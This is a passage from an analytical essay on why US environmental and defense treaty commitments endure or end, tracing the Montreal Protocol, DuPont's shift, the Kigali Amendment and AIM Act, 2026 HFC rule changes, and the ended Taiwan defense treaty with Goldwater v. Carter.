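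It is hard to say how much the cost-benefit figures influenced him. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave most of the credit to Shultz's interventions behind the scenes. DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) argues that economic arguments played a significant role. The figures at least made it harder for Hodel to present the treaty as a burden on the economy.

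Negotiators adopted the protocol on September 16, 1987. The Senate consented on March 14, 1988, by 83 votes to 0 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*), and Reagan ratified it three weeks later.

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of American capacity in the mid-1970s. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it argued that the evidence did not yet justify regulation. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association that opposed new controls. In September 1986 both began supporting international limits on CFCs. In March 1988, ten days after the Senate vote, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

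DuPont said it had followed the science in deciding to end CFC production. Two of its scientists reviewed the evidence in 1986 and concluded that continued growth in production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. On March 15, 1988, a panel organized by NASA reported that ozone losses had already begun over the northern hemisphere. One of the two scientists, Mac McFarland, had served on the panel, and within a week DuPont's senior managers accepted his recommendation to end production. An executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week.

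*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont mainly pursued its economic interests. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies had the expertise to make them. Refrigerator manufacturers could afford the higher price because coolant was a small part of their product's cost. But they had no reason to pay it while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. A DuPont manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

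The timing of DuPont's decisions doesn't show whether science or the threat of regulation drove them. The company stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new studies predicted less ozone loss, and resumed it in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole. But the threat of regulation had faded and returned at about the same times. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that the 1988 report did not require any particular policy, and that most companies using CFCs continued to defend the treaty's 50 percent cut. DuPont seems to have concluded that a complete ban was coming and that it would do better by helping to shape it.

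The profits were also less certain than the economic explanation suggests. Electronics companies were expected to be among the hardest customers to convert. The Commerce and Defense departments had asked Reagan to exempt the companies' main cleaning solvent, CFC-113, from the automatic 20 percent cut because the military had no substitute. But many manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont to invent a substitute. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

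DuPont spent over $75 million on CFC substitutes in 1988 and 1989 and then had an investment to protect. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. But the next year its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. In February 1992 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster schedule, and George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

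### Five parts of the design

The protocol began with a phase-down schedule that required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 percent and eventually by half. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its limit simply by closing factories and buying abroad. At later meetings, countries turned the cuts into bans and added other chemicals, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies had adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs.

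| Chemical | Main uses | Industrial countries' deadline | Developing countries' deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Cooling, aerosols, foam, cleaning | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil and stored crops | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Temporary substitutes for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

The deadlines allow exemptions for some uses and, for HCFCs, a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Because the dates were fixed, companies knew when a market for substitutes would exist and could decide when to build factories. Companies that had built them stood to lose money if a government abandoned the schedule and let the cheaper chemicals return.

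Longer deadlines for developing countries brought in governments that might otherwise have stayed out. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the originally controlled chemicals per person each year could delay the controls by ten years. The delay gave some foreign producers a temporary advantage over American ones, but their countries still had to commit to a deadline. American opponents of the treaty therefore couldn't argue that the rest of the world would go on using CFCs indefinitely.

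The Montreal Protocol prohibits members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Reagan's advisers wanted this provision to prevent other countries from profiting by staying out and to protect American industry from their exports. If the United States left, the same rule would apply to it, and American producers would lose their legal markets in member countries. This deterrent grew stronger with each country that joined, and eventually every country did.

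Developing countries also wanted money, arguing that industrial countries, which used more than 80 percent of CFCs, had caused the problem. The parties created the Multilateral Fund at a meeting in London in 1990 to pay developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million to build with CFC technology and $12 million with a substitute, the fund can pay the $2 million difference. Richer members replenish the fund every three years, and by early 2004 it had paid out more than $1.3 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004).

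The United States has historically supplied about a quarter of the money in the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. The fund supports American interests indirectly, by keeping developing countries in the treaty and helping them buy equipment that American companies sell. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (Rabe, 2026) attributes industry concern about recent cuts to American payments partly to worries about access to those markets. But Congress has to approve the money, so the United States can stop paying without leaving the treaty.

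The protocol's most unusual feature is the *binding adjustment*, which lets the parties tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers without asking each country to ratify the change. The parties must first seek consensus, but if that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after formal notice (*1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

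The London meeting used both methods, adding other chemicals by amendment and changing the 50 percent cut in the original CFCs to a complete phase-out by adjustment. When Bush sent the amendment to the Senate for its consent in 1991, he enclosed the adjustments only "for the information of the Senate" (Bush's *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*). In November 1992 another adjustment moved the CFC deadline up to 1996. The United States thus went from halving its use of those CFCs to ending it without a Senate vote on either change. If the changes had required ratification, 34 senators could have blocked either one.

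The Senate had approved this procedure in advance, as it had the procedure for extending the Nonproliferation Treaty. It also consented to all four amendments adopted before 2016. A party can withdraw from the Montreal Protocol on one year's notice after its first four years under the controls, so the protocol is no harder to leave than NATO. Its design raises the economic cost of leaving much more than the legal difficulty.

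### Title VI and the chemicals tax

Congress turned the treaty into domestic law with Title VI of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The House passed the act by 401 votes to 25 and the Senate by 89 to 10, although the act also covered acid rain and urban smog. Title VI lists the chemicals, sets deadlines for ending their production, and directs the EPA to give companies tradable allowances that shrink over time. It also restricts the release of coolants during repairs and requires the EPA to judge whether proposed substitutes are safe.

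Title VI of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up its phaseout schedule if the parties to the protocol adopt a faster one, so Congress doesn't have to pass a new law each time. Where the treaty and the statute conflict, the stricter rule applies. The statute's own deadlines would stay in force if the United States withdrew from the protocol.

A separate 1989 budget law taxed ozone-depleting chemicals according to the damage they do. The tax on the most common CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995. Limits on supply were raising CFC prices, so producers could have earned more on each pound while selling less. The tax took part of this windfall for the government and gave users another reason to switch to substitutes. Repealing the tax would also have cost the Treasury revenue.

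### The 1995 repeal bills

Republicans won control of the House in November 1994 for the first time in forty years, and many of the new majority wanted to cut environmental regulation. Tom DeLay of Texas, the majority whip, had run a pest-control business before entering Congress. On January 11, 1995, he introduced a bill to repeal all of Title VI (U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 475*). John Doolittle of California proposed a narrower bill that would have postponed the CFC ban from January 1996 to January 2000.

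If DeLay's bill had passed, the United States would have remained a party to the protocol but lost the main law it used to carry out its obligations, and its compliance would have collapsed.

A House science subcommittee chaired by Dana Rohrabacher, another California Republican, discussed both bills in September. Supporters said Bush had accelerated the phase-out because of an alarmist NASA press release. Fred Singer, a physicist who rejected the mainstream view, told the subcommittee that there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion". Robert Watson, a White House science official, answered that hundreds of scientists, some of them former skeptics, had prepared and reviewed the international assessments. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, also defended acting on the best evidence available (AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout*, 1995).

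The industry's testimony probably hurt the bills more. Kevin Fay represented the 250-member Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which DuPont had helped found under another name to resist controls on CFCs. He said its members had expected research to disprove the theory but had changed their minds after taking part in a scientific assessment in 1986. By 1995 many members had also spent years preparing for the deadline, and a delay would have rewarded competitors that had not.

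Three weeks after the hearing, Molina, Rowland and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize for their work on ozone. Neither bill became law, and American production of CFCs for most domestic uses ended on schedule that December. Bill Clinton could have vetoed a repeal, so the commitment could have faced a harder test. But the Republicans, who had just won Congress on a promise of less regulation, could not count on support from the main industry they were offering to deregulate.

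### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill insects, worms and fungi before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Its bromine destroys ozone. The parties added it to the protocol in 1992, and in 1993 the EPA ordered an end to American production by 2001 under Title VI. In 1997 the parties agreed on a deadline of 2005 for industrial countries and 2015 for developing ones. American growers complained that they would lose the chemical before their foreign competitors did. In 1998 Congress postponed the domestic deadline to 2005 so that American farmers would have as long as those in other industrial countries (Morrissey's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion and Regulation of Methyl Bromide*, 2004).

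The treaty allowed exemptions after 2005 for "critical uses" that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. George W. Bush's administration asked for 39 percent of the 1991 level for 2005, more than all the other applicants combined, according to Inter Press Service. The European Union led the opposition among governments. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that no country should get more than 30 percent. Some members of Congress threatened to take the United States out of the treaty if the parties refused, although Morrissey notes that American producers would then have lost their right to export to member countries.

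The parties failed to agree on methyl bromide exemptions in November 2003 and held their first extraordinary meeting the following March, in Montreal. The California Strawberry Commission sent representatives to ask for a larger exemption. The compromise set separate limits on how much methyl bromide each country could use and how much it could newly produce or import, so that countries with stockpiles would have to draw on them. The United States could produce or import 7,659 metric tons for 2005, compared with 4,494 for the other ten countries together. But the parties refused its request for a multiyear exemption, so it had to justify its needs each year.

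By the end of 2004 the United States had permission to use about 37 percent of its 1991 level of methyl bromide, close to what it had asked for. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA, arguing that the agency allowed more than the parties' decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that such decisions, made after the Senate has approved a treaty, are not enforceable in American courts unless Congress makes them law. The ruling showed how much the treaty's domestic force depends on Title VI of the Clean Air Act, although it concerned exemptions rather than adjustments to the schedule.

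The exemptions for methyl bromide shrank anyway. The parties approved just over 5,900 US tons for 2008, according to the Sun Journal, and the last American exemption for critical uses was for 2016, Barack Obama's final year. Farmers had gradually adopted other fumigants and growing methods. The protocol still permits methyl bromide for treating goods in quarantine and before shipment.

The growers behaved differently from DuPont because they had little to gain from the phase-out. They bought the chemical instead of making it, the alternatives often cost more or worked less well, and their competitors in Mexico had ten more years to stop using it. Electronics companies had also lacked a ready substitute, but cleaning was a tiny part of the cost of a computer, and they were used to changing their processes quickly. Strawberry growers had much less room to experiment, since a failed treatment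 could ruin a year's crop. The exemptions slowed the American phase-out for more than a decade, but they gave growers relief without the United States having to leave the treaty.

The same administration took a stronger position when American companies had substitutes to sell. In 2007 it supported an adjustment that brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs by about ten years. Manufacturers could already replace many HCFCs with HFCs, which the protocol did not yet control.

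## The Kigali Amendment and the US law behind it

HFCs replaced ozone-depleting chemicals, but a ton of a typical HFC warms the climate hundreds to thousands of times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide. Demand for HFCs was also growing quickly as more people bought air conditioners. On October 15, 2016, after eight years of negotiation, the protocol's parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase HFCs down.

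The Kigali Amendment reuses the protocol's design, including later deadlines for developing countries and help from the Multilateral Fund. It also bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined, starting in 2033. Most industrial countries must cut their production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut them by 80 percent. India, Pakistan and several Gulf states start later and finish in 2047. With full participation, the amendment would lower global warming in 2100 by about 0.4 degrees Celsius, according to Rabe.

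### A court ruling and a long wait

Barack Obama's administration had pushed for the amendment and thought it could carry out much of the agreement under existing law. Title VI of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA reject unsafe substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and in July 2015 the agency used this power to ban HFCs in some products because of their effect on the climate.

Two foreign producers of HFCs, Mexichem and Arkema, sued the EPA. On August 8, 2017, a federal appeals court ruled for them by two votes to one. Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote that a manufacturer that had switched from an ozone-depleting chemical to an HFC had already made the replacement the law required, and that the EPA could not order it to switch again because HFCs do not deplete ozone. Two American companies, Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's coolant business, and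 Honeywell, had joined the case on the EPA's side. Both sold newer coolants that would replace HFCs. They asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling, but in October 2018 it declined to hear the case.

States then began to regulate HFCs themselves, and thirteen adopted laws between 2018 and 2020, according to Rabe. Manufacturers that sold the same refrigerator nationwide faced the prospect of different rules in each state, which gave even companies with no new coolant to sell a reason to want a federal law.

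Donald Trump neither rejected the Kigali Amendment nor sent it to the Senate. In November 2017 a State Department official told the other parties that the United States supported its goals and approach, but gave no date for ratifying it. In June 2018 thirteen Republican senators, led by Susan Collins of Maine and John Kennedy of Louisiana, wrote to Trump asking him to submit it, arguing that staying out would hand an American advantage in cooling technology to China and other competitors. According to Harvard EELP's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, his EPA withdrew rules on repairing HFC leaks in large cooling systems in March 2020, although it expected this to raise emissions by the equivalent of 2.9 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

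### The AIM Act

Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in October 2019. Both had local interests to defend. Chemours has its headquarters in Delaware, and Honeywell opened a $300 million plant in Louisiana in 2017 to make a substitute for HFCs. More than 30 senators sponsored the bill, split about evenly between the parties.

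The main obstacle was a dispute over state laws. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Republican chairman of the Senate environment committee, wanted federal rules to override them. In September 2020 he, Carper and Kennedy agreed to stop states from regulating certain uses of HFCs for at least five years. Congress put the AIM Act into a year-end bill that funded the government and paid for pandemic relief, which the Senate passed by 92 votes to 6. Trump signed it on December 27, 2020, after several days of demanding larger relief payments. His signature is weak evidence that he supported the HFC provisions, because rejecting them would have meant vetoing the whole bill.

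The AIM Act requires the EPA to ration HFCs by issuing companies a shrinking number of allowances to produce or import them. The EPA must also reduce leaks and encourage companies to reuse old coolant. It may restrict HFCs in certain equipment, such as supermarket freezers or home air conditioners, by setting dates after which new equipment must use something else.

Congress wrote the rationing system's limits into the statute. The limits are percentages of a baseline calculated mainly from American HFC use between 2011 and 2013, and from 2022 onward they match the amendment's schedule for industrial countries.

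| Years | HFCs allowed, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 90 percent |
| 2024–2028 | 60 percent |
| 2029–2033 | 30 percent |
| 2034–2035 | 20 percent |
| 2036 onward | 15 percent |

The limits count each gas by its warming effect, so a company that gives up one ton of a coolant can sell four tons of another with a quarter of the effect. The EPA's rules on equipment have no such fixed numbers. The agency sets the dates in those rules after weighing cost, safety and the availability of substitutes, and a later administration can rewrite them.

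### Why the statute helped the treaty

Congress passed the main statute implementing the Kigali Amendment before the Senate consented to the amendment. For the original Montreal Protocol, the Senate consented first, in 1988, and Congress passed the main implementing statute two years later.

Congress passed the statute first, which required only ordinary majorities, and its sponsors could attach it to a bill that almost everyone wanted. A treaty has to win two thirds of the Senate on its own. If Joe Biden had sent the amendment to the Senate before Congress had regulated HFCs, opponents could have described it as a foreign agreement that would impose a new regulatory program on American households. By 2022 the program already existed, and voting down the treaty would not have removed it. Senators mainly had to decide whether American companies should follow the same schedule with the United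 States inside the treaty or outside it.

Passing the law before ratifying the amendment also gave companies time to start designing equipment and building production lines for the American limits. They could expect foreign customers for the same products once the United States joined. This order also reduced the risk that the United States would ratify a treaty and then fail to pass the law needed to comply.

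But opponents could also argue that the treaty added only obligations to foreigners, since the AIM Act already required an 85 percent cut in HFCs. Supporters answered that the treaty added market access, because members would have to stop trading HFCs with nonmembers in 2033.

### The 69–27 vote

A week after taking office, Biden told the State Department to prepare the amendment for the Senate within 60 days. It reached the Senate in November 2021, and the chamber consented to ratification on September 21, 2022, by 69 votes to 27. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, including Minority Leader Mitch McConnell, and all 27 votes against came from Republicans.

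Because 96 senators voted, the amendment needed 64 votes. Democrats and the independents allied with them supplied 48, so at least 16 Republicans had to support it. It passed with five more votes than it needed, a much weaker result than the unanimous vote for the original protocol in 1988.

China was the opponents' strongest issue. The protocol had classed China as a developing country since it joined, which gave it nine more years than the United States to finish its cuts and allowed it to draw on the Multilateral Fund. Barrasso, who had helped settle the terms of the AIM Act, called the treaty a handout to China. Before the final vote, Republicans Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah proposed an amendment to the Senate's resolution of consent. It declared that China was not a developing country and required the secretary of state to propose removing it from the protocol's list of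 developing countries. The Senate adopted the amendment 96 to 0.

Supporters of the treaty could easily accept this amendment because it did not change US obligations and the other parties could refuse the proposal. It let Republicans vote for the treaty while objecting on the record to how the treaty treated China. The amendment had no visible effect on China's position. At talks in July 2026, China was still arguing alongside other recipients for a larger fund, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

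The business lobby was unusually united behind ratification, with support from the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the main trade associations for cooling equipment. One of those associations, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, had once opposed controls on CFCs. Rabe points out that companies make cooling chemicals in many states and congressional districts, which gave members of both parties a local reason to support the industry.

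Lobbyists relied heavily on a 2018 forecast that ratification would add 33,000 manufacturing jobs by 2027 and raise annual exports by about $5 billion. The Alliance and another trade association, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute, had commissioned it from economists at the University of Maryland and a consulting firm. The sponsors had an interest in the result, and the forecast was out of date by the time of the vote. It compared ratifying the treaty with not joining, but it predated the AIM Act, which pushed companies toward the new technology whether or not the Senate approved the treaty. Ratification could therefore account for only some of the jobs, mostly those that depended on exports. Rabe notes that American exports of cooling equipment to Canada and other countries fell significantly in 2025. Trump's trade disputes probably explain some of the fall, but the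 predicted growth in exports looks doubtful.

Opponents also stressed cost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argued that restricting HFCs would make air conditioners more expensive to buy and repair. Prices did rise sharply in the following years. Rabe accepts that the AIM Act probably contributed, but also blames metal tariffs, more expensive materials, shortages of parts and skilled workers, and larger houses. In 2022, cost was a stronger argument against the AIM Act than against the treaty, since the act's limits would have stayed in place even if the treaty had been defeated.

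### A treaty in force and a weaker regulator

The amendment took effect for the United States in January 2023. Trump has not given notice of withdrawal from it or from the protocol, although he has given notice for the UN climate convention. His January 2026 list of international bodies to leave did not include the protocol, and American officials took an active part in the talks that July. According to Rabe, nobody in Congress has formally tried to repeal the AIM Act. A member introduced a resolution to cancel some of the EPA's HFC rules, but it did not pass.

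Even Project 2025, the conservative blueprint for Trump's second term, attacked the Biden administration's rules under the AIM Act without calling for the act's repeal. The Trump administration has taken a similar approach. On October 3, 2025, the EPA proposed to loosen the deadlines for several kinds of equipment, and in May 2026 it proposed to exempt refrigerated trucks and shipping containers from rules on repairing leaks. Rabe adds that the administration has reduced enforcement at the border. That could weaken the limits themselves, since smuggled HFCs do not count against anyone's allowances.

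The courts have left most of the program in place. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down rules on tracking and transporting containers of HFCs, but upheld the EPA's authority to regulate HFCs in blends with other chemicals. In August 2025 the same court upheld how the EPA divides allowances among companies. A separate case in Georgia was still pending in May 2026, according to Harvard EELP. In that case, a coolant company argues that Congress unconstitutionally gave the EPA the power to make laws.

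### Grocers against manufacturers

The largest change so far came in May 2026, when the EPA gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses another five or six years to stop buying new cooling systems that use the most harmful HFCs. The Biden administration's rules would have required them to stop in 2026 or 2027. Neither version required a store to replace a working system or stopped it from repairing one.

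Supermarkets matter more than their number suggests because a typical one holds about 3,500 pounds of coolant and loses a quarter of it to leaks each year, by the EPA's estimate. American grocers also had more to change than European ones. Rabe reports that more than 26,000 European supermarkets had switched away from HFCs by 2020, compared with about 600 in the United States. Food retailers had asked for more time, citing the price of the new systems and a shortage of technicians to service them.

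The administration presented the delay as a way to lower food prices, and the EPA estimated the savings at $976 million by 2050. If grocers passed all of it on, shoppers would save roughly 12 cents per person a year. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, reports that the EPA fully counted only the lower purchase price of older equipment and left out the losses of American manufacturers that had prepared for the original deadlines.

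Those manufacturers objected strongly. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory and hired in Virginia and Iowa to be ready on time. Lennox told the EPA that it had spent millions of dollars on raw materials and that a delay would cancel orders. Solstice Advanced Materials, which makes substitutes for HFCs, suggested a shorter extension as a compromise. John Hurst, director of the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, told Chemnick that the rule punished companies that had invested and rewarded those that had not, including foreign competitors that could keep selling old models in the United States.

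Manufacturers benefit when customers have to buy new products, so their complaints don't prove that the original dates were reasonable. In December 2023, the Biden administration had itself given air conditioner installers an extra year to use up old stock. But the manufacturers had spent money to meet a government deadline, and they are among the domestic companies Trump had promised to help.

The dispute resembles the one over methyl bromide under George W. Bush. Strawberry growers had to pay for a substitute that someone else would profit from selling, as grocers do now, and both times the government gave the buyers more time without leaving the treaty.

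The delay probably changes who uses HFCs more than how much the country uses. The statute sets the national limit, and the EPA can't raise it for supermarkets. If stores keep buying HFC systems, they will compete with owners of existing air conditioners and refrigerators for a shrinking supply. A Hillphoenix director told the EPA that this would raise prices for retailers and consumers. Systems bought during the extension will also need refills for years afterward, when the limit will be much lower.

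### The Multilateral Fund

Rabe writes that Congress has also halted US contributions to the Multilateral Fund, which pays for other countries' transition. By October 2026 the fund had approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 developing countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The parties had to agree in 2026 on a budget for 2027 to 2029. They had approved a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, about half of it left over from the previous period. In May 2026 the protocol's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029.

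American officials argued at the July talks in Bangkok that this was too much. They said the panel had priced "maximalist" scenarios instead of assessing what countries needed, and joined New Zealand in complaining that an earlier overestimate had left a large sum unspent. Canada, Japan and the European Union also wanted estimates based on how much HFC countries actually used, not the maximum the treaty allowed.

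These donors had some good arguments. The panel admitted that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 developing countries still outside the amendment would join. But the pandemic caused much of the underspending from 2021 to 2023, so the leftover money was weak evidence that countries needed less. Developing countries also have to finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030 while they start to cut HFCs.

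The panel later lowered its estimate slightly, to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The parties met in Kigali in November, ten years after adopting the amendment there, and settled on $695 million. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million will be new contributions and $335 million will come from unspent funds. The total is 28 percent below the previous budget and covers 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need. The secretariat called the support adequate, but many delegates thought it did not reflect what developing countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

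It is not yet clear whether the United States will pay any of the $360 million. The secretariat announced the sum without breaking it down by country. The protocol bases contributions on the formula that divides the UN's budget, but assigning the United States a share would not guarantee payment. Congress would have to reverse its decision to stop paying. At its historical share of a quarter, the United States would owe about $90 million over three years.

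New contributions will be about a quarter lower than in the previous period. The drop is roughly what would result if the United States paid nothing and every other donor paid as much as before. It could also come from smaller cuts by all the donors, who had less reason to add money while $335 million remained unspent.

### Rabe's four supports and the grocery rule

In April 2026, a month before the EPA's rule for supermarkets, Rabe explained why US HFC policy had held up better than other US climate policy. He emphasized industry support, the states' readiness to act on their own, a separate statute that both parties had passed, and the threat of losing foreign markets. He expected the administration to delay parts of the program but doubted that the country would abandon it. The May rule fits that forecast, but it also shows that some of these factors do little to protect the program's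 details.

Industry support has protected the AIM Act from repeal, but it did not preserve the deadlines for supermarkets. Manufacturers had more money at stake than in 2022 and made many of the same arguments, but this time an important group of American companies opposed them. The administration could help grocers without attacking the statute, so it did not need to defeat the coalition that had passed it.

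In February 2026 the EPA repealed its "endangerment finding", the formal judgment that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which was the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. The AIM Act remained in force because it is a separate statute that does not depend on that finding. When the agency wanted to help supermarkets three months later, it had to use its discretion under the act to change their deadlines, and the act's national limits did not change.

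States can now offset some of the EPA's loosening of HFC rules. According to Rabe, the AIM Act's restrictions on state rules ended in January 2026, and a coalition of 19 state attorneys general opposed the EPA's proposal in November 2025. California has restricted HFCs in large new supermarket systems since 2022, so the federal delay does little for grocers there. If more states follow, national chains will face the differing state rules that helped persuade Congress to pass the AIM Act. But states cannot pay the country's share of the Multilateral Fund, and many will keep the federal deadlines.

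The threat to foreign markets has probably not mattered yet. The amendment limits a country's total production and consumption of HFCs, not which stores use them, so the supermarket rule does not by itself violate it. The ban on trade with nonmembers would apply only if the United States left, and not until 2033. By then the ban could be severe, since 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). It would not cover some of the newest coolants, which contain no HFCs and are outside the treaty's controls, but the most common coolant in new American home air conditioners is about two thirds HFC.

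A country that remains a party can also lose trading rights for breaking the rules. The parties first used this penalty in November 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea. The other parties would find it much harder to do the same to the United States, which makes many of the chemicals and machines they buy.

A harder test will come in 2029, when the statute cuts the national limit from 60 percent of the baseline to 30 percent. The EPA's current rule for issuing allowances runs only through 2028, so the agency must write another, and the AIM Act requires it to set the 2029 allowances by October 1, 2028, while Trump is still president. By then, supermarkets and homeowners may be paying more for coolant, partly because of the May rule, and could ask for relief. The EPA used its own discretion to give grocers extra time, but it cannot lawfully issue more allowances than the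 statute permits. If it tried, manufacturers of substitutes could sue, and they could show concrete financial injury, which a member of Congress suing over NATO probably could not. Raising the limit would require Congress to amend the statute.

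## Two treaties of the same form that the United States left

NATO, the Nonproliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment all went through the Senate as Article II treaties. Their survival doesn't show that Senate consent helps a commitment last, because a list of survivors leaves out the treaties that went through the same procedure and ended.

Suppose the United States joins 100 agreements, 90 of them with the Senate's consent, and later leaves half of those with consent and half of those without. Of the 50 that remain, 45 have Senate consent. Someone who studied only those 50 might conclude that Senate consent helped them survive, although it made no difference. They would have to look at the 50 agreements that ended, 45 of which also had Senate consent, to see the mistake. Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable.

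The United States chose to leave two Article II treaties that resemble ones it kept. The defense treaty with Taiwan made nearly the same promise as those with Japan and South Korea, and the UN climate convention, like the Montreal Protocol, tries to limit damage to the atmosphere. Two cases are too few to measure how much any feature helps a commitment survive, but they show that the features these treaties had don't guarantee survival.

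### The defense treaty with Taiwan

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan. The United States still recognized it as the government of all China, and the two governments signed a defense treaty on December 2, 1954. The American promise to "act to meet the common danger" covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, where the United States could station forces, according to the text in the USC US-China Institute's *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1954). The treaty would last "indefinitely", but either side could end it on a year's notice.

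Communist aircraft had been bombing islands off the Chinese coast that the Nationalists still held, and the US Seventh Fleet was helping to evacuate one group of them, the Tachens, when the Senate consented to the treaty on February 9, 1955. The vote was 64 to 6, according to Keesing's Record of World Events' *Evacuation of Tachen Islands* (1955). The Senate also rejected, by 60 to 10, an amendment that would have ruled out extending the guarantee to the other coastal islands.

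The treaty survived changes of the party in power in 1961, 1969 and 1977, but by 1977 the United States had already withdrawn much of what supported it. Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972 to win Communist China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and he accepted the eventual withdrawal of American forces from Taiwan as a goal. The United States had several thousand troops there at the time and fewer than 1,000 by 1978. Beijing also demanded that the United States end the treaty as a condition of full diplomatic relations.

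On December 15, 1978, Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognize the government in Beijing on January 1 and give Taiwan the required year's notice that it was ending their defense treaty. The Senate had voted 94 to 0 that summer to ask for consultation before any change to the treaty, but Carter told congressional leaders only hours before his announcement. The senior advisers who later talked him out of withdrawing troops from South Korea supported this decision. The treaty ended on January 1, 1980, while Carter was still president.

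### *Goldwater v. Carter*

Barry Goldwater, an Arizona senator and former Republican presidential candidate, and 24 other members of Congress sued Carter, according to EBSCO. A district court ruled that historical practice required the Senate to take part in ending a treaty. An appeals court reversed and upheld Carter's power (Oxford University Press' *Goldwater v. Carter*). On December 13, 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty expired, the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Six justices favored dismissal but disagreed on why.

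| Justices | Preferred outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | Dismiss | Ending a treaty is a political question that courts should not decide |
| Powell | Dismiss | Congress as a body had not opposed Carter |
| Marshall | Dismiss | Gave none |
| Blackmun, White | Hear full argument | The questions were too important to settle without it |
| Brennan | Rule for Carter | Only the president can recognize foreign governments |

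William Rehnquist argued, in the opinions published by Justia, that the Constitution sets no procedure for ending a treaty and that different treaties might call for different procedures. He also thought that Congress, unlike a steel company whose mills the president had seized, could defend itself without the courts because it controls military spending and foreign trade.

Lewis Powell replied with a hypothetical in which a president puts a defense treaty into effect after the Senate has rejected it. The Constitution plainly forbids this, but on Rehnquist's reasoning the courts would have to stay out of that dispute too. The Senate had debated a resolution requiring its approval to end any defense treaty, but Powell did not count this as opposition from Congress because the Senate never took a final vote.

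William Brennan's argument was the most favorable to Carter but also the narrowest. He reasoned that the treaty depended on the view that Taiwan's government was the legitimate government of China, so a president who withdrew recognition could also end the treaty. His reasoning would not help a president leave NATO or a climate treaty, because neither depends on which government the United States recognizes.

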